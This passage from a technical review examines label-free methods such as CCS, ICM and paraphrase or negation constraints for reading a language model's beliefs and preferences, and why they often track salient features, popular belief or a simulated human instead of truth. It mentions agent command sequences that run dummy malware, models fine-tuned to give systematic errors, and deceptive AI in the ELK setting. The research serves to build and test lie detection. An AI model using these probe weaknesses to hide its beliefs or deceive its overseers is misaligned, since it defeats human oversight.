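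The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a more realistic security task with 3,438 sequences of ten commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini. About two-thirds of the sequences only carry out the assigned task, and the rest also download and run a dummy malware file. The test was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except easy-to-hard training on the 70B model, which reached 0.87. Easy-to-hard training doesn't use the unbalanced training set, and on the 8B model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached there with balanced data.

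In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, Canavan and colleagues report that performance was low even with balanced data, because of salient features such as the length of the answer. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths on average, so a probe that tracked length would have distinguished them poorly. The dataset also contains a shortcut, because a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. The methods did poorly even though they could have used this to raise their scores.

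#### Questions without a definite answer

A good truth score should be close to neutral on a question that has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and applied every method to Llama 3.1 70B. They wanted extreme scores for the maths and intermediate ones for the politics. Their measure of relative confidence is

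R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G is the set of scores on maths, P is the set of scores on politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose the maths scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores have the same average and a variance of 0.25, R is 0.94, which is close to ideal. If they have the same average and a variance of 4, the method is as confident about politics as about maths and R is 0.5. If their average also differs by 4, R falls to 0.25, because much of the variation now separates the two subjects.

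Every label-free and easy-to-hard method had an R below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. CCS had a low R because it separated the examples by subject, scoring maths and politics differently whether or not the claims were correct. Bootstrapped prompting was accurate on maths but classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

CCS probes are overconfident partly because of their loss. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can always improve its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. The confidence term falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, and the consistency term stays at zero. A CCS output of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the model is 99% sure, and a user can't rely on it to identify questions the model cannot answer.

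### Attempts to combine probes

Canavan and colleagues tried to make the methods more robust by combining 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble. They reasoned that truth might be one of the salient features in a dataset even if it is not the most salient. The probes were either random directions or the leading principal components. In one version, they compared each new probe with the ensemble so far and reversed its sign if the two disagreed on more than half of the examples. In the other, they gave more weight to probes that performed well on the labelled number comparisons.

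They also trained a single probe on both labelled number comparisons, which were easy, and unlabelled hard questions, adding the supervised loss on the comparisons to the CCS loss on the hard questions. They hoped that CCS would find features relevant to the hard task and that the labels would exclude features unrelated to truth.

Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. PCA ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. In the test that mixed maths solutions with political claims, an ensemble weighted by the easy labels ranked the maths solutions less well than it should have. Agreement between probes is weak evidence of truth, since many directions can partly reflect the same prominent feature.

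Two technical changes also failed to help. Canavan and colleagues rescaled every probe to have the same variance so that those with the highest variance would not dominate an ensemble, but this made performance worse on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. They also tried Cluster-Norm, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately to suppress distracting features. It did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the same problems.

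Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, or more elaborate consistency conditions. They suggest that a rough classifier could balance a training set before a probe is fitted, but a classifier that followed the wrong feature would balance the set on that feature instead of the intended one.

### How artificial the failures are

Researchers planted the random words, Alice's opinions, the professor, the punctuation and the changes of tense. Because only the planted text changed, these experiments show clearly what caused each failure, but they give little evidence of how often such features occur in practice. The preference for poems about the sun is just as artificial.

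The political statements and news comments are real, as are their competing features, and researchers intervened mainly by choosing tasks in which the features conflict. Political leaning and factual correctness are uncorrelated in LIAR, but in other datasets they might coincide often enough to hide the problem. The negated sentences are partly artificial because Levinstein and Herrmann wrote them for the test, although "not" is an ordinary word. The command sequences on Ctrl-Z came from a working AI agent that the experimenters had told to attack. Together with the sentiment direction that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA, these cases show that a probe can find the wrong feature even when nobody planted one. There are too few cases to estimate how often this happens.

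All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. T5 dates from 2020, Chinchilla from 2022, LLaMA 30b from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters in *Did you lie?*. Most of the models in the probing experiments had also learned only to predict text. In *Discussion*, Farquhar and colleagues accept that the lack of models trained to act as agents is a significant limitation, since a text predictor may have no beliefs of its own to distinguish from those of the people it imitates.

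It is unclear whether these failures would be more or less common in current models. T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance suggests that further training can make the right answer more prominent, and all four of Cooney's detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. But Cooney's result concerns how easily a detector can recognise lies, not which feature a label-free search returns when there are several candidates. Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable models to represent the beliefs of many other people and agents, which would give the search more features it could return instead of the model's own knowledge.

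## Additional consistency constraints and what they leave open

Because so many features can achieve a low CCS loss, researchers have tried adding requirements that truth meets and other features might not. For example, a truth probe should not depend on irrelevant words and should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. These requirements exclude some false solutions, but they have much less effect on features that resemble truth, such as what most people believe.

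### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) deals with distractions such as the added words "Banana" and "Shed" by subtracting each answer's mean within groups of texts instead of across all texts. CCS can learn the added word only through the XOR of the word and the answer. Suppose the activation along the XOR direction is 2 for texts ending in "positive. Shed" or "negative. Banana", and −2 for the other two combinations. The "positive" texts then average zero, as do the "negative" ones, so ordinary mean subtraction changes nothing. But among the "Shed" texts, every "positive" text has the value 2 and every "negative" text has −2, so subtracting each answer's mean within this group sets all these values to zero. The difference between true and false answers remains as long as "positive" is the right answer for about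 half of the group.

The method averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. The researcher doesn't need to know about the added words. Averaging is meant to prevent the algorithm from clustering by truth, because each pair contains one true text and one false one.

The table gives percentage accuracy on Mistral-7B. The first two rows use film reviews, and the others use claims that often involve common misconceptions.

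| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain question | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Told to read literally | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Same, as Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering helped a lot with the random words, but with Alice's opinion it helped only CCS. It made no real difference to the effect of the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. It also helped little when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems with a professor's opinion.

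Some of the original failures were milder in these experiments. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion mostly pushed CCS accuracy towards chance, and only a few probes tracked her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried. The effect of such distractors on a probe evidently depends on the model.

The method can fail if the average of a pair reveals the answer. Both texts in a pair contain the same film review, so their average could carry the review's sentiment. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, "positive" would be correct for every pair in one cluster, and subtracting the means would delete the truth feature. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about knowledge. The higher accuracies suggest that this assumption held well enough on their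 data, but checking it on a new dataset would require labels.

Even perfect clustering would not rule out popular belief. If most people accept one text in a pair and reject the other, averaging hides popular belief just as it hides truth.

### Invariance to paraphrase

A method from EleutherAI, VINC-S, adds the requirement that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores. (The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.) The researcher writes several versions of each statement and looks for the direction w of length one that maximises

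wᵀ[αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup]w.

The first matrix rewards variance between statements, the second penalises variance between paraphrases of the same statement, and the third rewards opposite projections for a statement and its negation. The last matrix is optional and uses labels. The Greek letters weight the terms, and the best direction is the top eigenvector of the combined matrix.

The new term excludes rules that depend on wording. A probe that tracks whether a question contains the letter "z" will be inconsistent across paraphrases, because rewording can add or remove a "z". A probe that tracks whether the question mentions an animal passes, because it gives the same result for "Are cats mammals?" and "Do cats belong to the mammals?". Probes that track sentiment or popular belief also pass.

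EleutherAI tested VINC-S on language models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. A simple probe trained on labels reached 0.63, and a mix of variance and negation consistency reached 0.611.

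Every setting that included variance and left out negation consistency did about equally well, so the paraphrase term added little. Negation consistency, the original idea behind CCS, made the results worse. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The benchmark may have been somewhat unfair to the method, because the probes used activations at a token position where the fine-tuning had not shaped the models' behaviour. Even so, these results give no good evidence that paraphrases help. The researchers also still needed labels to decide which end of the direction corresponded to "true".

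### Comparing a statement with its opposite

Ordinary CCS compares "Yes" with "No" after the same statement. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, also compare the statement with an opposing one. They pair a harmful claim about a social group with a safe counterpart, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and train a probe with the usual CCS loss. They then compute two new scores, which can flag a bad probe but don't affect training.

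One score, the contradiction index, is

CI = p(x⁺)·p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻)·p(x̄⁻),

where x is the safe statement, x̄ is the harmful one, and the signs stand for "Yes" and "No". It is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other score, polar consistency, averages the squared gaps between p(x⁺) and p(x̄⁻) and between p(x⁻) and p(x̄⁺), since agreeing with a statement should match rejecting its opposite. It turns negative if the probe favours one statement after "Yes" and the other after "No". Values near zero are good, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 also scores zero, which is why the contradiction index is needed.

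For "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", a truth probe with outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 has a contradiction index of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The animal probe outputs 0.95 for both sentences, because both mention an animal, and scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The index therefore detects a false solution that the CCS loss does not. But a probe that outputs 0.95 for every sentence without "not" and 0.05 for every sentence with it also scores 0.095, even though it uses no information about cats.

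Sadiekh and colleagues applied the scores to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322, which they take as evidence that the probes respond to meaning. But a probe that only detected the word "not" would also stop working when the word was removed, so the control cannot rule out that explanation. The scores changed little (by 0.030 and 0.073) between a dataset made only of negations and one that also included free rephrasings, which is more reassuring.

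Sadiekh and colleagues' worked example shows that a probe that always prefers the harmful statement gets almost the same scores as one that always prefers the safe statement. They restricted the comparison to layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, which requires labels. The pairs contrast harmful with safe claims, so a probe that tracked hostility would do well whether or not the model represented the claims as false.

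### Removing the expression subspace

A probe may also track the reply a model is about to give, which depends on the question's wording. If the question changes from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same judgement requires the opposite reply. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence from a probe.

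They present the same question and proposed answer under two different instructions, a and b, and subtract one activation from the other:

hᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ − hᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾.

Everything except the instruction is the same, so the difference reflects how the model has been asked to respond. Over many inputs, these differences concentrate in a few directions, typically about eight, which Jang and colleagues call the expression subspace. If E is a matrix with these directions as its columns and w is the probe, the corrected probe is

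w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w.

The vector w′ is w minus its component in the subspace. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the subspace is the second axis, then w′ = (3, 0).

The table gives the AUROC for judging whether an answer is correct, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset. The original probe was trained on the ordinary yes/no question and scored 0.815 on it.

| Changed instruction | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe fitted under the changed instruction |
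|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |

Jang and colleagues kept all four conditions out of the data used to find the subspace. That data did include negated questions about entailment and safety, so the first row shows that the correction transfers to a new task. It included no instructions under which "No", "False" or "0" meant correct, so the other rows show that the correction also works for new kinds of instructions. Three directions found from the negated questions alone came within 0.005 AUROC of the full subspace. On safety judgements, the correction raised the AUROC under negation from 0.480 to 0.891.

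These are the best results of any repair discussed here, but the probe still needs labels. Finding the subspace doesn't require them, but computing w does, because w is the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. In a variant, Jang and colleagues fitted w to the model's own yes/no verdicts instead. On inputs where negating the question changed the verdict, the corrected probe still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. That shows the signal is stable, but a probe trained to match a model's verdicts would presumably reproduce its lies too.

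Reading an earlier layer has much the same effect. Halfway through the network, the uncorrected probe scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one. The gap between the two scores appeared only in later layers.

The correction removes whatever changes with the instruction and nothing else. The number of people who would accept a proposed answer does not depend on whether the model must reply "Yes" or "No", so the correction would probably not affect a probe that tracks popular belief.

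### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that failed on the poems about the sun, uses a much richer idea of consistency. It has no probe. It searches for a complete set of labels for a dataset, D, that maximises

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the researcher shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records the natural log of the probability it assigns to yᵢ. For four labels, the sum is −0.42 if each gets a probability of 0.9 and −2.77 if each gets 0.5. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

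Mutual predictability has its own degenerate solution, giving every example the same label. The consistency term is supposed to prevent this. For maths problems and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Taken literally, this rule still permits labelling every answer false, so avoiding that outcome probably also depends on how the search works.

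Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring those logically connected to examples it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations of the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
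4. It accepts the change if U goes up. If U goes down by an amount δ, it accepts with probability exp(−δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels. A drop of 1 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 2, but only 14% when T is 0.5. The search can also relabel examples it has already labeled.

On GSM8K maths solutions and TruthfulQA, Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. ICM also reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the same as with correct labels, compared with 60% for people. The results were so good that the researchers at first suspected a mistake, and one of them replicated the findings with separate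 code.

The coherence requirement did not lead ICM to labels that always favour poems about the sun. Such labels are perfectly coherent, and a model that saw enough of them could probably predict the rest, but nothing in the search favoured them over labels based on an ordinary idea of a good poem. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, acknowledges that ICM cannot find concepts that are not salient to the model, and that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles.

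Coherence can also pick out many different concepts from the same data. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM separately for different groups of people, such as the residents of a country or the supporters of a US political party. They used the labels as examples in a prompt and asked the model to predict the group's other opinions. Accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for political affiliation, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples had the group's real answers. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the scores fell by about eight points.

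That is a success for their purpose, which was to represent a range of values. For someone looking for a model's own beliefs, it is a warning. The same objective produced Democratic labels when the prompt described a Democrat and Republican labels when it described a Republican, so a high coherence score cannot show whose view the labels express. (The method did not work for everyone. It brought no significant gain for political independents, Nigeria or Russia.)

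Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM on their harder datasets, so it is unclear how well it would perform on them. They instead used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which takes less compute, citing a comparison by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* in which the two methods produced labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also warn that when nobody has correct labels, a failure may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

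### Listing the candidates

Burns, who led the original CCS paper, expected that a consistency search might find the wrong truth-like feature, but argued that the approach could still work. A model probably benefits from tracking whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true. It gains little from tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. There should therefore be only a few truth-like features, and a researcher could find them all by repeating the search and excluding those already found. Burns guessed that choosing between them would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

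Burns also suggested ways to choose between candidate features without labels. On questions too hard for any person, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50/50, while a feature for the model's own belief should give confident ones. If another candidate represented what a deceptive AI would say, that AI would have to keep track of its lies, so the places where the two candidates disagree should be easier to predict from the deceptive AI's representations than from honest ones.

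The first of these tests looks doubtful because people hold many confident but mistaken opinions about hard questions. CCS probes also tend to be overconfident, so a confident output is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. The second test is only a sketch, and it assumes that a researcher can tell which parts of a network belong to which simulated speaker.

Farquhar and colleagues dispute the premise that there are few candidates. A capable model has to predict how many people and other AI systems will behave, so it may represent what each of them believes. Each set of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions. The simulated agents could also be as knowledgeable as the model. For example, a model that plans for the possibility that it is wrong about something might represent an agent that shares all of its beliefs but one. If a researcher wants to check that one belief,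 the search could return the simulated agent's answer instead of the model's.

They admit that they have no solid empirical evidence for this, and they tried but failed to show CCS recovering the beliefs of a political group. They also think it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. Showing such a difference in the network's mechanism is one of the things that would change their minds.

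Whether the candidates disagree on questions people can answer may matter more than how many candidates there are. Picking one feature out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so if the candidates do disagree on such questions, a few dozen well-chosen labelled ones could in principle be enough. If two candidates agree on all of them, no number of labels can separate the two. The enumeration argument also works only if the model's own belief is among the candidates. Farquhar and colleagues see no evidence that CCS has ever recovered that belief, rather than the belief of a simulated speaker who usually agrees with the human raters.

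### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this kind of failure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which shaped much of the later work on reading beliefs from networks. In their central example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. People use cases where they know the answers to train a "reporter" that answers questions about the vault from the AI's internal state.

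A good reporter would translate what the AI knows. But training could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The two reporters agree whenever the person is right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing photograph in front of the camera, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

Consistency checks do little to expose a simulator of human beliefs. A sensible person who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks it has not been stolen, gives the same answer to a reworded question, and does not change their mind when asked to reply "True" instead of "Yes". Their beliefs also predict one another, the property ICM rewards. A simulator of that person can therefore pass every test described above. People do contradict themselves sometimes, so stricter checks might catch a simulator that copies their mistakes.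 However, Farquhar and colleagues note that the 2021 report anticipated a bad reporter that learns to appear consistent.

The threat is less direct for a linear probe. A large reporter could simulate a person itself, but a linear probe can only read what the network has already computed, so it can become a human simulator only if the activations already contain something close to "a person would believe this". That seems unlikely for a network trained only to play Go, but quite likely for a language model, which is trained largely to predict what people write.

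### A theorem about unsupervised learning

Disentanglement is the task of recovering the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without labels or further assumptions.

Suppose that nature draws d factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d greater than one, from a distribution with density

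p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d),

so that the factors are independent, and that some function g turns them into the data, x = g(z). The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Someone who sees only x cannot tell whether the underlying factors were z or f(z), because a different function, g∘f⁻¹, produces the same data from f(z).

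The case of two independent standard normal factors shows why. Let

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes z₁ and z₂ equally. If z₁ were shape and z₂ were colour, a method that returned u and v would fit the data perfectly without separating shape from colour. For other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normal variable, rotates the result and converts back.

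Like Farquhar and colleagues' result about CCS, the theorem shows that an objective is compatible with many wrong answers, but it does not apply directly to CCS. The theorem assumes unpaired data, whereas a CCS probe learns from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that should have opposite truth values. The theorem also concerns factors with a continuous density, but a statement's truth value is either 0 or 1 (although a model's degree of belief could be continuous). Finally, a CCS probe has to find only one factor, in a network that training has already organised in some way.

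Restricting the search to linear functions also matters. If the activations were a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of them normally distributed, then by a standard result on independent component analysis, the factors could be recovered without labels, up to their order, sign and scale. That would be a form of identifiability, since it leaves only a known set of equivalent answers. But the factors that compete with truth are often far from independent of it. Popular belief, for example, agrees with truth on most easy questions. Even if the recovery worked perfectly, the researcher would have an unordered list of factors and no mathematical basis for telling which one was truth.

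## Consistency conditions on objectives and why many objectives satisfy them

Adapting CCS to objectives requires rules that every objective obeys, much as truth obeys the rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right. In 2023, Hänni, writing for a team of six researchers, proposed a general recipe: list the relations that a concept satisfies, then search the model for features with that "shape". If a model assigns unknown utilities to outcomes, a supervised probe has no labels to learn from, but a search for utility-shaped features might still succeed.

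Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers two obvious relations for preferences. Asymmetry means an agent that prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x. Transitivity means an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Both apply whatever the agent prefers, so a search based on them needs no labels.

### A probe for preferences

The simplest design gives every outcome a score. The researcher writes descriptions of outcomes, such as "the user's program runs without errors", records an activation h(x) for each, and computes

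s(x) = w·h(x) and q(x, y) = σ(s(x) − s(y)),

where q(x, y) is the estimated probability that the model prefers x to y.

With this design, every choice of w satisfies both conditions, including a direction in the activations that tracks the length of the description. The probabilities q(x, y) and q(y, x) always sum to one because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1. Scores are numbers, so if s(x) > s(y) and s(y) > s(z), then s(x) > s(z). A confidence term would rule out a probe that gives every outcome the same score, but, as in CCS, it would favour high-variance directions, so salience alone would determine the result.

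The conditions have more force if the model reads both outcomes in one prompt. The researcher records an activation h(x, y) for the pair, fits q(x, y) = σ(w·h(x, y) + b), and adds up three terms:

L_asym = [q(x, y) + q(y, x) − 1]²,

L_trans = q(x, y)·q(y, z)·q(z, x),

L_conf = min{q(x, y), 1 − q(x, y)}².

A probe that always favours the outcome mentioned first has q(x, y) = q(y, x) = 1, so its asymmetry loss is 1. The transitivity term penalises cycles. It is 0.729 if all three of its probabilities are 0.9, and 0.081 if q(z, x) is instead 0.1, as transitivity requires. But a probe that detects which description is longer still satisfies both conditions, as does one that detects which outcome involves more money.

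### Counting consistent preferences

Five outcomes form ten pairs. A probe can rank either outcome in a pair higher, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A set is transitive only if it puts all five outcomes in order, with one beating the other four, another beating the remaining three, and so on. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such orderings, and each corresponds to exactly one set of answers, so only 120 of the 1,024 sets are transitive.

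| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Consistent sets | Consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | 0.00001% |

Random answers to a long list of comparisons will almost never be consistent, so consistency is good evidence that a probe tracks something orderly. But the number of consistent rankings also grows with the number of outcomes compared. Choosing one of the 120 rankings of five outcomes takes about seven bits of information, and choosing one ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,770. Reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, so the 120 rankings form 60 mirror-image pairs, which is the same sign ambiguity found in CCS.

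Linearity may not narrow the choice much either. If the activations for 500 descriptions are linearly independent, which is possible in a space of several thousand dimensions, then for any set of scores, and therefore any ranking, there is a weight vector w that produces it. As with CCS, testing the probe on new outcomes would exclude memorised rankings but not other real features.

### Gambles and plans

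A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Economists infer this from choices between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Independence means that if the agent prefers x to y, it still prefers x after both are mixed with the same chance of z.

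Hänni's team suggested turning each axiom into a term in a probe's loss. Alternatively, the probe could give each lottery a utility and require that

U(x with probability p, otherwise y) = p·U(x) + (1 − p)·U(y).

This is a much stronger condition than transitivity, but Hänni concedes that the expectation of any random variable satisfies it. Suppose a model represents expected rainfall. A 50% chance of 10 mm and a 50% chance of 2 mm gives an expected 6 mm, as the equation requires, whether or not the model has a preference about rain. Hänni suggests that prompting or fine-tuning might make the model's utilities more prominent. The search would then depend on salience, and searches for truth that relied on salience have often found the wrong feature.

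Another proposal was to look for planning. An agent that compares its options and takes the best one should represent its current situation as being worth as much as the best option:

V(now) = max over options of V(next).

Hänni proposed testing this on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. But the equation, which gives a fork the value of its better ending, holds for every goal. If a fork leads to endings worth 3 and 7 under one goal, and 5 and 1 under another, it is worth 7 under the first goal and 5 under the second. A model that predicts an opponent's moves might contain values for the opponent's goal as well as its own.

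Hänni also imagined writing down how beliefs, goals and actions relate to one another and searching for all three at once. This joint search would exclude more features, but Hänni placed it in a "hyperoptimistic limit" in which researchers had robustly solved decision theory. The team had not run any of these new experiments when it published the proposal.

### What behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It infers rewards from an agent's behaviour, described by a policy, the rule that determines the agent's action in each state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They found that this set is large and called the problem degeneracy.

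The rewards that make an observed policy optimal always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total. Any other constant reward has the same effect unless the agent can change how long the task lasts. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Like the confidence loss in CCS, this removes a degenerate solution but leaves many others.

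Even informative rewards can differ without affecting behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell considered giving an agent extra reward for moving between states. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the new reward is

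R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the potentials cancel except at the start and end. The end contributes nothing if the potential there is zero, or if discounting shrinks it to zero in an endless task. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the best policy remains the best.

For example, suppose an agent walks from a room into a hall and then to an exit, receiving 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. Suppose we also give the hall a potential of 5 and the other two places 0, with no discounting. The rewards become 5 and −4. The agent may now seem to love the hall and hate leaving it, but its rewards still add up to 1. If it turns back from the hall to the room instead, it gains 5 and then loses 5, for a total of 0.

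Ng and colleagues also proved that without further assumptions about the environment, only transformations of this kind and multiplication by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. It also notes that combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce ambiguity about the reward, since a reward that fits one maze may not fit another.

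### A rational agent and its mirror image

More tasks may not help if the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and wants to infer their values. They represent the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

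Any reward whatsoever fits some planner. An observer can propose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. More interestingly, define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it does its best to minimise the reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who skilfully pursues R therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite of R and always chooses the worst action for getting it. Observing behavior in more situations can't distinguish the two if one keeps choosing the best action for their goal and the other keeps choosing the worst.

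Preferring simpler descriptions gives us little reason to reject the second one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs, so the two lengths are nearly the same. An anti-rational planner needs as much skill to fail perfectly as a rational one needs to succeed, but the program has to encode that skill only once in either case.

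Simplicity can even favour worse descriptions. Suppose R_π gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair always reproduces the policy. It is also about as simple as any pair that fits can be, because every such pair must contain enough information to produce π, and this one contains little else. A sensible account of the person must also include which purchases were mistakes and which reflected real preferences, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer, but they support the claim with qualitative arguments and present it as a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was very short.

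They propose solving this by adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation alone cannot supply. They accept that existing methods can perform well on well-specified problems, but argue that this success depends on assumptions already built into those methods.

The mirror-image pair resembles a CCS probe with its weights reversed. One reliable label settles the sign of a CCS probe, and one observed choice could likewise decide between two mirror-image preference probes if the agent tends to choose what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour cannot justify this assumption about the planner. The CCS probe needs a similar assumption, since a label for "cats are mammals" fixes the sign of a model's beliefs only if the model believes that cats are mammals.

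With AI systems, unlike with people, researchers can inspect the planner as well as the behaviour. If they found a mechanism that scores plans and selects the one with the highest score, they could reject the anti-rational description. They would have to examine the part of the network that uses the scores, because they could not tell from the scores alone whether a high number marks a good plan or a bad one. Reversing the sign of every score, and of every weight applied to them, would make a high number mark a bad plan without changing anything the network does.

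The reward R_π also has a counterpart inside a language model. Before writing each word, the model computes a score for every possible next word, and higher scores make words more likely. These scores are transitive and directly control behaviour. A search for a consistent ranking that influences action might therefore return these scores and lead us to conclude that the model's objective is to do what it does. That conclusion is always true and doesn't help us predict how the model would behave in a new situation.

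### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences in the first place. They used 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked: "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the utility of each outcome as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

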